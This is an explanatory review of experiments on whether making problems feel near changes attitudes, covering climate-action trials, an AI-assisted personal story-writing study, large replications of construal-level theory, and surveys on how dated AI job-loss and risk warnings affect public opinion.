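Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action in a single experiment. They invited researchers around the world to propose tasks, received 36 proposals and kept 11 that were feasible in many countries and took no more than about five minutes. One task aimed to reduce psychological distance. Others included writing a letter for a child to read in the future and reading gloomy messages meant to provoke negative emotions. According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, 258 researchers took part.

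The analysis covered 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to do one of the 11 tasks or, as a control, to read a passage from a literary text. That makes nearly 5,000 people per group, slightly more than the 4,400 that the British experiment on near and far places would have needed to detect its likely effect.

Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as higher carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they worked on a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they completed, up to eight, paid for a real tree, so this outcome measured effort as well as opinion.

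| Outcome | Effect of the distance task | Best result of any task |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (0 to 100) | +2.3 points | The distance task |
| Policy support (0 to 100) | Higher, by less than the best task | +2.6 points, letter to a child |
| Willingness to share | Higher, by less than the best task | +12.1%, gloomy messages |
| Pages completed for trees (0 to 8) | Lower | No task beat the control |

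The gain in belief is well established, with a 94% chance that the true figure lies between 1.6 and 2.9 points. Belief was already about 86 out of 100, so the task closed roughly a sixth of the remaining gap. It had its largest effect on people who were unsure about climate change, and it raised belief even among those below 35, whom Vlasceanu and colleagues count as sceptics. However, it hardly changed sceptics' support for policies such as a carbon tax. The researchers had to use a statistical model to estimate what people believed before the task, so these comparisons between audiences are less secure than the averages.

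As in British Columbia, the control group read nothing about climate change, so part of the gain could come from thinking about the subject at all. That can't explain all of it, because some of the other climate tasks had almost no effect on belief. The trial shows that the task increased belief, but not that it did so by making climate change feel closer. Felt distance was not one of the four outcomes, and a message about nearby damage also gives people evidence that the damage is real.

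The fall in tree planting is harder to interpret. The distance task was one of four that seemed to reduce it, along with the letter, the gloomy messages and an appeal to work together, and these four also took the longest. People who had set aside half an hour for the survey may have had less time left for the pages of numbers. When the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent, five tasks appeared to increase planting, but the distance task was not among them. This adjustment is doubtful because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people took. People who spend longer on a writing task may be more conscientious, which would also lead them to complete more pages.

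Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that dwelling on the harm made planting a tree seem futile. They think it less likely that people felt they had already done enough by supporting policies or agreeing to share a post, since those who did so planted more trees, whichever task they had been given. But this doesn't rule out that explanation, because people who care about the climate will tend to do more of everything, even if each good deed makes them slightly less inclined to do the next. The lack of any increase is easier to explain, since about 53% of the control group completed all eight pages, so a task could only increase planting among the rest.

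In a linked study, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting. The global averages may understate the tasks' effects in some places. The most effective tasks had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than in the sample as a whole.

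### Imagining the future in the United States

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 tasks on 7,624 American adults, against a control group that did none. Unlike the global trial, it measured how distant climate change felt to participants. They also said whether they intended to do more or less of 12 things, such as flying, eating vegan meals and donating, and how much each change would help if many people made it. Separately, they rated how willing they were to share news headlines and petitions about climate change.

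In two of the tasks meant to make climate change personally relevant, people wrote comments on why climate headlines mattered to themselves or to people they knew. These two tasks increased willingness to share the headlines the most, by 16% in the version about people they knew. Participants were rating the same headlines they had just commented on, which must have helped, but they also became more willing to share petitions they had not commented on. Neither version made them intend to do more about climate change themselves. Linking climate change to a moral value they held, or telling them what other Americans think about it, didn't either.

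Imagining the future strengthened intentions more. In a guided exercise, people pictured themselves or a fictional character living in either a bad future that climate change could cause or a good one that climate action could bring about.

| Future imagined | With oneself in it | With a fictional character in it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Stronger intentions, the largest effect of all 17 tasks | Stronger intentions, the fifth largest effect |
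| Good | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Putting oneself in a story about the future seems to have helped, but only when that future was bad. If personal closeness were enough, the good future should have worked too. The exercise with the largest effect also increased fear, anger and the sense of risk, and any of these might explain its effect.

Participants in one task wrote a letter to a child they knew, who would read it as an adult in 2050. This task came second for intentions and did well on every other outcome. Unlike the guided exercise, it had no control group tested at the same time. Sinclair and colleagues ran most of the trial in February 2024, added the letter and two other tasks in June, and compared all three with the February control group. Anything that changed in between, such as the weather or the news, could have affected the comparison.

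None of the tasks designed mainly around future thinking made climate change feel closer in time, place or social terms, although the researchers had expected them to. People can evidently become readier to act without any change in felt distance, at least as questionnaires measure it. Perhaps climate change already felt fairly close to the participants, as it did to the students in Perth, because the trial excluded anyone who denied climate change or its human causes. Or perhaps people can picture themselves in a burning town for ten minutes without changing their general view of when and where climate change will do its damage. Either way, the success of these tasks does not support the third assumption, that feeling close makes people act.

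The trial also gives some reason to doubt that people mainly need to know which actions work. Calculating a carbon footprint, or learning how much various actions reduce emissions, made people think those actions were more effective but did not make them intend to do more. The guided exercise about a bad future for oneself increased people's intentions to act without making them think the actions were more effective.

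Both trials tested writing a letter to a child, and the effect varied with the outcome measured. In the global trial, the letter raised policy support more than any other task but reduced tree planting. In the American trial, it strengthened intentions. Sinclair and colleagues rightly point out that the number task does not direct people towards anything they could do regularly in daily life, but stating an intention to drive less takes little effort. They also tried to record whether people clicked through to real petitions, but lost some of the data to a programming error. Neither trial therefore provides evidence that a task of this kind changes what people do in the following weeks.

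### Writing a story about one's own life

The biggest changes in felt closeness come from experiments on other topics. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write about their own lives in a possible future, with help from a language model. Each participant first answered questions about things like their health and routines. The system used the answers to write an opening scene, predict how that future would affect the person and draft a plot. The participant then continued the story, and the system suggested the next few words whenever they paused. Participants accepted about 17% of the suggestions, and those who accepted more did not feel closer to the issue than those who accepted fewer.

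The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 American participants. In the story group's scenario, participants phoned to book a specialist and learned that the wait was 14 months because the hospital had lost a federal grant for training doctors. The second experiment had 894 participants, and its story described a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted payments, navigation and phones. The writing took six or seven minutes.

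Each experiment had two control groups. One only read an expert-written story on the same topic, so comparing it with the story group shows whether a personalised story that people write themselves has more effect than an ordinary persuasive text. The other used the same writing system for an unrelated subject (meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours). Comparing it with the story group controls for the novelty and effort of writing with the machine, but not for what people learned about the topic from their stories.

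The comparison between participants' own stories and the expert story has fewer confounds for satellites than for science funding. The expert satellite story described the everyday effects of a cyberattack, much as participants' stories did. The expert science story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, so it differed from a participant's story about a delayed appointment in subject and mood as well as author.

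The table gives the story group's advantage in standard deviations. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked everyone beforehand to rate their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 7, and counted 1 or 2 as low familiarity.

| Participants | Closeness, against expert story | Closeness, against unrelated writing | Attitudes, against expert story | Attitudes, against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, everyone | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
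| Low familiarity | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Higher familiarity | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Satellite security, everyone | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Low familiarity | 0.40 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Higher familiarity | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The method made both topics feel closer by almost the same amount. The gain of 0.36 or 0.38 over an expert story is about the same as the effect of the Maldives map on felt geographical distance. The figures above 0.80 apply only when the comparison group has not thought about the topic at all. Some of the gain may reflect the exercise itself, because one question asked whether people could "clearly imagine" how cuts to science funding could affect them personally, and the story group had just spent six minutes imagining this. But the story group also rated science funding as more relevant to their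 lives, at 7.3 on a nine-point scale against 6.7 for readers of the expert story, so practice does not explain the whole gain.

Attitudes to science funding changed much less. The 0.16 advantage over the expert story arose partly because that story's readers supported science funding slightly less than people who had written about celebrities. Over that second group, the advantage was 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.24. One of the two attitude questions was also poorly suited to the story. It asked how much American science had benefited people over the past decade, and reading about a future appointment gives people no obvious reason to change their answer. The other asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The story group said 19.4% on average, compared with 17.2% and 16.8% in the control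 groups.

Attitudes to satellite security changed far more. For example, willingness to vote against a candidate who had cut satellite security funding averaged 72 out of 100 in the story group, 62 among readers of the expert text and 58 among those who wrote about something else. However, these are questionnaire answers given straight after the task.

Participants' comments suggest why a vivid story doesn't always persuade. Some participants in the science-funding experiment found the 14-month wait effective because it was specific, while others rejected it as unrealistic. Among those who criticised the satellite exercise, 37% found the scenario implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the science-funding experiment, about 13% of the criticisms came from people who had focused on their own predicament and thought less about funding as a public question. A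 climate campaign runs the same risk if it tries to get people thinking about energy policy by asking them to picture their own kitchen flooded.

### Familiarity and settled opinions

In all eight comparisons in the table, the story method had larger effects on people who knew little about the topic. This finding is fairly secure for closeness. When Ashkinaze and colleagues used the full seven-point scale instead of a cut-off, greater familiarity still predicted a smaller gain over unrelated writing in both experiments, even after they corrected for the number of characteristics they had tested. Someone who has never thought about satellites has more to learn, for example that her card payments depend on them.

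The evidence that familiarity matters is weaker for attitudes. In the science experiment, the advantage over the expert story was 0.32 among people with low familiarity and zero among the others, but the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 0.01 to 0.63. In the satellite experiment, familiarity made a significant difference only in the comparison with unrelated writing, and not when the researchers used the full scale.

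Familiarity also cannot explain why attitudes to satellites changed more than attitudes to science funding, because average familiarity was just under 3 out of 7 for both topics. Even people who were relatively familiar with satellite security changed their attitudes more (by 0.47 against the expert story) than people who knew little about science funding (0.32).

Ashkinaze and colleagues favour a related explanation, that people had more settled opinions about science funding than about satellite cybersecurity. People can know little about research grants and still have firm views on government spending. Over two years, US national news outlets published about 30 times as many stories mentioning science funding as stories mentioning satellite cybersecurity. In the control groups, political ideology accounted for 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7% for satellite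 cybersecurity. In the science experiment, 13.7% of participants mentioned an opinion they already held, compared with 6.5% in the satellite experiment.

This evidence fits the explanation, but the two experiments differed in other ways. The researchers rewrote the attitude questions for the second one because answers to the first set had changed so little. They also lengthened the opening scenes and changed the language model. They checked several other explanations for the gap, including the new interface, differences between the samples and answers bunched at the top of the scale, and none accounted for it. The better questions could still be a cause. A fairer test would use the same questions for several topics, some familiar and politically divisive and others not.

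If settled opinions do limit the effect, attitudes to climate change should be hard to shift, because most people have heard about it for years and, in the United States, their views follow party lines closely. Even a method that makes climate change feel much closer would then probably have an effect on attitudes closer to the 0.10 to 0.16 for science funding than to the 0.54 to 0.67 for satellites. That would still be larger than the average effect of 0.06 in the pooled climate experiments.

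### Why the mediation analysis does not settle the question

The story group felt closer to both topics, and people who felt closer were more supportive. To test whether feeling closer made people more supportive, Ashkinaze and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the stories' effect on support came through closeness. This is the same kind of analysis used for concern in the British survey of 2010.

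Compared with unrelated writing, writing the story raised closeness by 0.80 standard deviations. Among people who had done the same task, each additional standard deviation of closeness went with about 0.41 more support for science funding. The part of the effect that runs through closeness is therefore 0.80 × 0.41, or 0.33. The total effect on support was only 0.10, which leaves −0.23 for the part that does not run through closeness.

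| Comparison | Total effect on attitudes | Part through closeness | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against expert story | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Satellite security, against expert story | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Satellite security, against unrelated writing | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

Random assignment shows only that the task caused the change in closeness. The 0.41 is a correlation between two answers that people gave in the same sitting. As with the correlations in the climate surveys, a third factor, such as admiration for scientists, could have influenced both answers.

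The negative remainder suggests that something of this kind may have happened. Taken literally, it means that writing the story also reduced support for science funding by 0.23 in some way unrelated to closeness. This is possible, because some participants lost sight of the policy. A simpler explanation is that closeness affects support less than the correlation implies. If each standard deviation of closeness raised support by 0.12 instead of 0.41, the effect through closeness would be 0.80 × 0.12, or about 0.10, and there would be no remainder.

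The researchers calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to eliminate the part of the effect that ran through closeness. In the science experiment, it would have to create a correlation of about 0.40 between closeness and attitudes, after accounting for which task people did, and in the satellite experiment, about 0.6. Those are high correlations, though in the Australian climate surveys scepticism alone had a correlation of more than 0.7 with felt distance.

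Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with an effect of closeness but do not establish one. They also tested their system as a package, so they cannot tell whether the personal details, the opening scene or the act of writing produced the results. They suggest removing one component at a time. If researchers could create versions with the same facts, effort and emotion that differed only in how close the topic felt, any difference in attitudes would be much better evidence for an effect of closeness than a mediation analysis can provide.

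## Replications of construal-level theory, 2015 to 2026

Psychologists have also tested construal-level theory itself, asking whether distance makes people think more abstractly. For a long time, the evidence seemed to show that it does. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, pooled 267 experiments from 106 papers. The average effect size was 0.475 (confidence interval 0.405 to 0.545) in the 125 studies that measured the direct effect of distance on abstraction, and 0.526 in the 179 that measured further effects on evaluations, predictions and behaviour. Some studies measured both. Psychologists conventionally call effects of about 0.5 medium-sized.

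The direct effect also looked dependable. Researchers who had trained under Trope or Liberman found an average effect of 0.469, and independent teams found 0.482. The effect had not shrunk over the years and was similar for all four kinds of distance. The main exception was that online experiments found much smaller effects than in-person ones. But if journals prefer positive results, the published averages of both groups will be similarly inflated, so their agreement is only reassuring if they publish everything they find.

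Soderberg and colleagues looked for signs of publication bias. Small studies give scattered results, so roughly equal numbers should fall above and below the average effect, but in this literature too few fell below it. The trim and fill method adds imaginary studies to the sparse side until the two sides match. It added 39 for the direct effect, which lowered the average to 0.299, and 59 for the further effects, which lowered their average to 0.383.

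The researchers still preferred their original figures because trim and fill can overcorrect when the true effect varies between studies, as it probably did here. They also argued, correctly, that unreliable questionnaires make effects look smaller, which would offset some of the inflation. But they acknowledged that nobody can tell which bias is larger.

### How a correction for missing studies works

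A hypothetical example shows how large the inflation can be. Suppose the true effect of distance on abstraction is 0.08, researchers test it with 35 people in each group, and journals publish only significant results in the predicted direction. A difference must reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the published average is about 0.58. With 500 people per group, the threshold falls to about 0.12 and the published average to about 0.16. The small studies exaggerate the effect even though they are honest and well run, because they are published only when chance has inflated their results.

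*Z-Curve Plot* (2025) lists several families of methods for correcting such inflation. A selection model estimates how much more likely journals are to publish significant results than null ones, then gives the published null results more weight to make up for the missing ones. Suppose 20 published experiments are significant, with an average effect of 0.60, and eight are not, with an average of 0.05. The plain average is 0.44. If journals publish every significant result but only one null result in ten, the eight null results represent 80 experiments, and the corrected average is 0.16.

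Regression methods use the link between sample size and effect size. They fit a line through the published effects and extend it to a study so large that it has no sampling error. In the example with 35 and 500 people per group, the line passes through 0.58 and 0.16 and ends at about 0.01. The true effect was 0.08, so the method overcorrects in this example.

Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, note that no method performs best in all conditions, and that researchers can choose among methods that give different results. They therefore average across methods, as Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2023) also do. The models they combine differ in whether they assume a real effect and whether they assume publication bias. A model gets more weight if the published results are more probable under it. If the models with no effect received 60% of the weight, and the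 models with an effect gave an average estimate of 0.20, the combined estimate would be 0.08.

Maier and colleagues applied this approach to the 2015 data on construal-level theory in a 2024 preprint, which Calderon and colleagues summarise. The corrected direct effect was close to zero. The literature also contained far more positive results than studies with such low statistical power should produce. For example, if seven experiments each had a 50% chance of detecting an effect, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time.

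But an estimate near zero does not prove that there is no effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post about this method, argues that the method can pull real effects towards zero. In the example above, 0.08 is a compromise between 0 and 0.20, and neither group of models supports 0.08 itself. The blog is also critical of construal-level theory. Its *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had predicted that a planned replication in many laboratories would find effects below 0.2.

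### Seventy-eight laboratories

That replication began with *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project* (Keil, 2020), which cited signs of publication bias and small samples as reasons for a "health check" of the theory. Calderon's group published the results in April 2026. Reviewers had commented on the plan before data collection, and the researchers had registered the code for their main analyses in advance. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions supplied usable data from 11,775 people, whose average age was just under 22.

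Each participant took part in one of four experiments, all using the Behavior Identification Form. Two repeated the founding experiments on time and place. The laboratories were spread around the world, so each replaced New York and Los Angeles with its own city and a distant one in the same country. In Gothenburg, for example, participants imagined a new home either just outside the city or just outside Kiruna, over 1,200 kilometres away.

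Calderon and colleagues found no suitable original studies for social distance and likelihood, so they adapted the same designs. For social distance, participants described the actions of an invented person. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who is 26 and shares several of her interests, or about Paul, who is 44 and shares none. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend who had either a 95% or a 5% chance of needing to move.

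| Kind of distance | Original effect (d) | Replication effect (d) | 95% confidence interval of the replication | Change in felt distance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Social distance | No original | −0.27 | −0.35 to −0.19 | 1.58 |
| Likelihood | No original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 | 1.98 |

For time, the effect was in the predicted direction but only 9% of its original size (0.08, down from 0.92). With an effect of 0.92, a randomly chosen person who imagined next year would think more abstractly than a randomly chosen person who imagined tomorrow about 74% of the time. With an effect of 0.08, this would happen about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On the 19-item form, the "next year" group chose 9.41 abstract descriptions on average and the "tomorrow" group chose 9.09.

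The 1998 result's confidence interval, 0.18 to 1.66, lies just above the replication's. The interval for the original experiment on place was 0.06 to 1.03, so a true effect of 0.1 would fit both the original and the replication. That would still be much smaller than most researchers had assumed. The typical earlier experiment on the direct effect had 70 participants and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.68 or more. An 80% chance of detecting the effect of time that the replication found would require 4,927 participants.

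Participants described a dissimilar person's actions more concretely than a similar person's, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. This happened because the questionnaire's abstract descriptions were more pleasant, and people preferred them for someone like themselves. When the researchers adjusted for how pleasant each description was, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006. The same adjustment raised the effect of time to 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. Time therefore probably has a small effect on answers to this questionnaire, but the effect is uneven, since five of the 19 actions showed it clearly and five showed the reverse.

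A faulty questionnaire is unlikely to explain such small effects. In earlier tests, telling people to think abstractly or concretely changed their scores on the questionnaire by 1.42 standard deviations. Moving an action from tomorrow to next year had about 6% of that effect. Distance could still have a larger effect on kinds of abstraction that the questionnaire doesn't measure. Calderon and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Nguyen and others suggesting that a modified version may detect a larger and more reliable effect of time.

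### Other replications and a random audit

Most of the few earlier replications had also raised doubts. In 2006, Wakslak, Trope and others reported seven experiments in which people consistently thought more abstractly about unlikely events. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated part of that work in *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (2020) and did not reproduce the finding.

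Results on moral judgment were mixed. In 2008 Eyal, Liberman and Trope found that people judge distant wrongs more harshly and distant good deeds more favourably than near ones. Gong and Medin found the opposite in 2012. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes four larger studies meant to resolve the conflict. Distance in time had no systematic effect, but social distance had the effect that Eyal and colleagues had reported. At least one of the theory's predictions about judgment has therefore been replicated, though the reason for the effect remains open.

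*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate. The team sampled the 20 studies at random to avoid picking weak ones, or famous ones that are unlike the rest. The replications had 6,513 participants in all, with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, equivalent to a d of less than about 0.2.

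The multiple of 2.5 comes from a method by the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, which tests whether an effect is so small that the original study would have had little chance of detecting it. A failure by this standard means that the original study was too small to be good evidence for the effect, though the effect may still exist. The audit's abstract gives the same interpretation. The abstract does not name the 20 studies or give a result for each, so the audit deserves less weight than the replication by the 78 laboratories, whose data and materials are public. The audit's advantage is breadth, because it did not depend on two founding experiments.

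### The defence of the theory

Two commentaries on the replication appeared in the same journal. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory and lists faults in the replication: participants who were inattentive or not answering in their native language, translations that changed the meaning, and descriptions of distance that were weak, confusing or mixed up with pleasantness. It also cites recent large, preregistered studies supporting the theory. The commentators reanalysed some of the data and ran a new replication, and both showed an effect of distance in time.

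Inattention is a concern, but the amount measured could not have hidden the original effect of 0.92. About 17% of all participants, and 21.5% in the experiment on time, could not correctly say afterwards which distance they had read about. When Calderon and colleagues excluded these people, the effect of time remained 0.08, although its confidence interval then just included zero. If everyone who failed the question had ignored the instructions, and everyone else had responded as in 1998, the effect would still have been about 0.7. Some inattentive people will have guessed the right answer from the six options, but a great many would have had to do so to bring the effect down to 0.08.

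Poor translation is also unlikely to be the main cause. Over a third of the participants came from laboratories in the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand. An effect of 0.92 in those countries and none elsewhere would have produced an average of about 0.35. Calderon and colleagues also did not find that effects varied by country or language. This check is less sensitive than the project's size suggests, because each laboratory had only about 37 people per experiment. Still, the researchers estimated that the true effect of time in a new laboratory would probably lie between −0.13 and 0.29, and even the top of that range is less than a third of the 1998 result.

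The objection that the descriptions of distance were too weak is harder to accept for time, since the replication used the same "tomorrow" and "next year" as the original. If those words are too weak to change how people think, they were also too weak in 1998. The commentary's criticism of the manipulation checks is more convincing. Participants rated how distant "something taking place tomorrow" felt, not how distant painting a room tomorrow felt. The large changes in the last column of the table therefore show that people understand a year to be longer than a day, but not that people who imagined painting a room next year felt far from it.

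The new replication and the reanalysis matter mainly as evidence about the size of the effect of time. Calderon's group also found an effect, so another study that finds one doesn't contradict their result. The theory would regain its former importance only if the effect were several times larger than 0.08 under conditions that researchers can specify beforehand. Better instructions and more attentive participants might produce an effect that large, and a large experiment designed jointly by both sides could test whether they do.

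*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories* also raises questions about design and measurement, but it mainly argues that psychologists should stop treating such results as a theory's success or failure. It recommends documenting the theory and its evidence in standard, reusable formats, so that researchers can revise the theory as results accumulate. This would help because construal-level theory predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. On a literal reading, an effect of 0.08 confirms the theory, but a theory that any positive effect can confirm gives communicators little guidance. Its supporters had also presented the link between distance and abstraction as a fundamental feature of human thought, and Calderon and colleagues reasonably expect such a feature to have an effect larger than 0.08.

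### What changes for climate messages

Most of these replications tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, and none tested whether people who feel close to a problem do more about it. Their findings weaken one theoretical reason to expect that presenting a problem as close will matter, but they do not alter the results of the climate experiments, which compared near and distant messages directly.

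If distance affects behaviour through abstraction, the size of that effect is roughly distance's effect on abstraction multiplied by abstraction's effect on behaviour. Suppose moving an event from next year to tomorrow changes abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction changes support for a policy by 0.3 standard deviations, an invented but generous figure. Support would then change by 0.024 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 27,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. By the same arithmetic, the average downstream effect of 0.526 in the 2015 meta-analysis cannot have come through abstraction, because each standard deviation of abstraction would have to change behaviour by more than six standard deviations. Either those results are inflated or distance influences behaviour in some other way.

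The replications also weaken the theory's argument against near messages, illustrated by the protest that looks worthwhile a year ahead but not the day before. That example gave the protest's purpose a weight of 0.7 for next year and 0.3 for tomorrow. Participants in the replication chose abstract descriptions about 50% of the time for next year and 48% for tomorrow. If those shares were used as the weights, which is a crude assumption, the protest would be worth 1.9 next year and 1.7 tomorrow, and the person would go in both cases. Communicators who avoid near messages for fear of this reversal rely on the same doubtful step as those who use them because of the theory.

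Near messages may also be useful for reasons that don't involve abstraction. A homeowner who reads the name of her suburb in a wildfire warning may look for more information because she realises the warning applies to her. She may also find it clearer what to do, as goal-setting theory predicts. Researchers need to test each explanation separately, by varying relevance or practical guidance while keeping the distance of the danger the same.

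## Experiments on telling people that AI is near, 2024 to 2026

People who warn about AI often give a date. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) is the closest test so far of whether an earlier date makes such a warning more effective. Menon and Zhang told Americans that "transformative AI" would bring job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Transformative AI means AI able to change society on a very large scale, for example by replacing human workers in most professions. As in most of the climate experiments, nearness made little difference.

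### Job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060

Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read a short text, each with a different date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts described experts' predictions that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The fourth group read no timeline.

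Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. They rated their confidence in those estimates and how much they worried about losing their jobs. They also gave their views on policies including limits on automation, funding for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

As with the British Columbia posters, only comparing the dated texts with each other can show the effect of nearness. Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for the policies. Compared with no timeline, the three texts together made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but no more supportive of any policy. Individually, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss.

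The published abstract is more reliable on this point than UC Merced's account, which opens by saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. That statement conflicts with both the abstract and the account's own later description of the 2060 result.

If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. A non-significant difference between two groups of that size is consistent with a true benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment is evidence against a large effect of nearness, but not a small one. It would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, the average for climate messages in the 2026 meta-analysis.

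As with the posters, the results for the near and distant dates may differ very little even though only the 2060 result is significant, so it doesn't establish that a distant date worries people more than a near one. These invented figures give an example.

| Text (invented example) | Extra worry compared with no timeline (d) | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
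| 2030 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 2060 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| All three combined | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Here the 2060 text reaches statistical significance and the other two just miss it, although the three differ by only 0.04. The combined result is also significant because the group is larger. Menon and Zhang found the same pattern, and chance could easily produce it even if all three texts work equally well.

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, though they acknowledge that they did not test the credibility of expert forecasts. Their conjecture is plausible. Suppose a reader thinks the 2026 forecast has a 5% chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a 50% chance. Even if losing her job in 2026 would trouble her five times as much as losing it in 2060, she would have only half as much reason to worry about the nearer forecast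 (0.05 × 5 = 0.25, against 0.5).

One problem with this conjecture is that a 45-year-old who took the survey would be 81 in 2060, so the forecast hardly threatens her own job. If it still worried her, the mere mention of AI and unemployment may have been enough to do so.

Participants' own estimates of when machines would take their jobs partly show whether the texts made automation feel closer. UC Merced reports that the texts did not meaningfully change these estimates, though readers may have expected automation somewhat sooner. The second assumption, that a message can make the problem feel close, therefore seems to have failed here, as it did with the rainfall videos in Perth. Menon and Zhang present their findings as a challenge to the idea that immediacy mobilises public support. The experiment shows that stating an early date is not enough, but it provides little evidence about what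 people would want from the government if they believed the date.

### The limits of one text about jobs

Most people know someone who has been unemployed, but nobody has experienced an AI system escaping human control or causing human extinction, so people may respond differently to a date for such an event. The policies also had little to do with catastrophe. A reader who rejects a universal basic income because of its cost might still support safety tests for powerful AI systems.

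Each participant read one short text once. Someone who hears the same forecast for months from newspapers, an employer and colleagues may come to believe it. Menon and Zhang note that their survey could not track how individuals' views change over time.

The fieldwork also took place before the AI advances and incidents of 2025 and 2026. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that more than a third of US workers were using generative AI by the end of 2025, and that the average worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to it within two years. If the credibility explanation is right, a near date should work better on people who already see AI as a near-term risk. But AI may also feel less distant to them already, leaving less distance for a message to reduce. Repeating the experiment with new dates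 could show which effect matters more.

### Articles about benefits and risks

Opinions about AI can change, despite the null result on policy. In May 2024, two months after Menon and Zhang's survey, other researchers ran an experiment on 3,036 Americans, published in Science Communication in 2025. Some participants read a mock news article of just over 400 words about the benefits of AI, and others read one about its risks, such as surveillance and students no longer learning to write. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The table shows the difference from the control group, in points on a seven-point scale.

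| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The risks article had larger effects than the benefits article and also made regulation seem more important. Several differences between this experiment and the job-loss experiment could each explain why their results differed. The articles here were longer and gave reasons to expect several kinds of harm, and the question about regulation was easier to agree with because it named no particular rule or cost.

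The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The people left in the article groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than those in the control group, which could account for part of the differences.

A single sentence without an argument has much less effect. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) told some Americans that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and others that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the optimistic sentence, 55% after the pessimistic one, and 58% among people who read neither.

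Party loyalty may also make people less resistant to warnings about AI than to warnings about climate change, because AI is less politically divisive. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, observe that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. In the story-writing experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, attitudes changed more on the less politically divided of the two topics, although neither was about AI risk.

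Choi also varied the timing in *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes*, an online experiment from 2023. Participants read news coverage on the good and bad sides of AI, set in the near or more distant future. The near version made AI seem riskier but not more beneficial. This is some evidence that an earlier date can raise perceived risk, but perceived risk is a poor guide to policy support. The British text about nearby climate damage, for example, made people see more risk to themselves but did not change their support for climate policy.

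### Warnings of catastrophe

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Warnings of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. People were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

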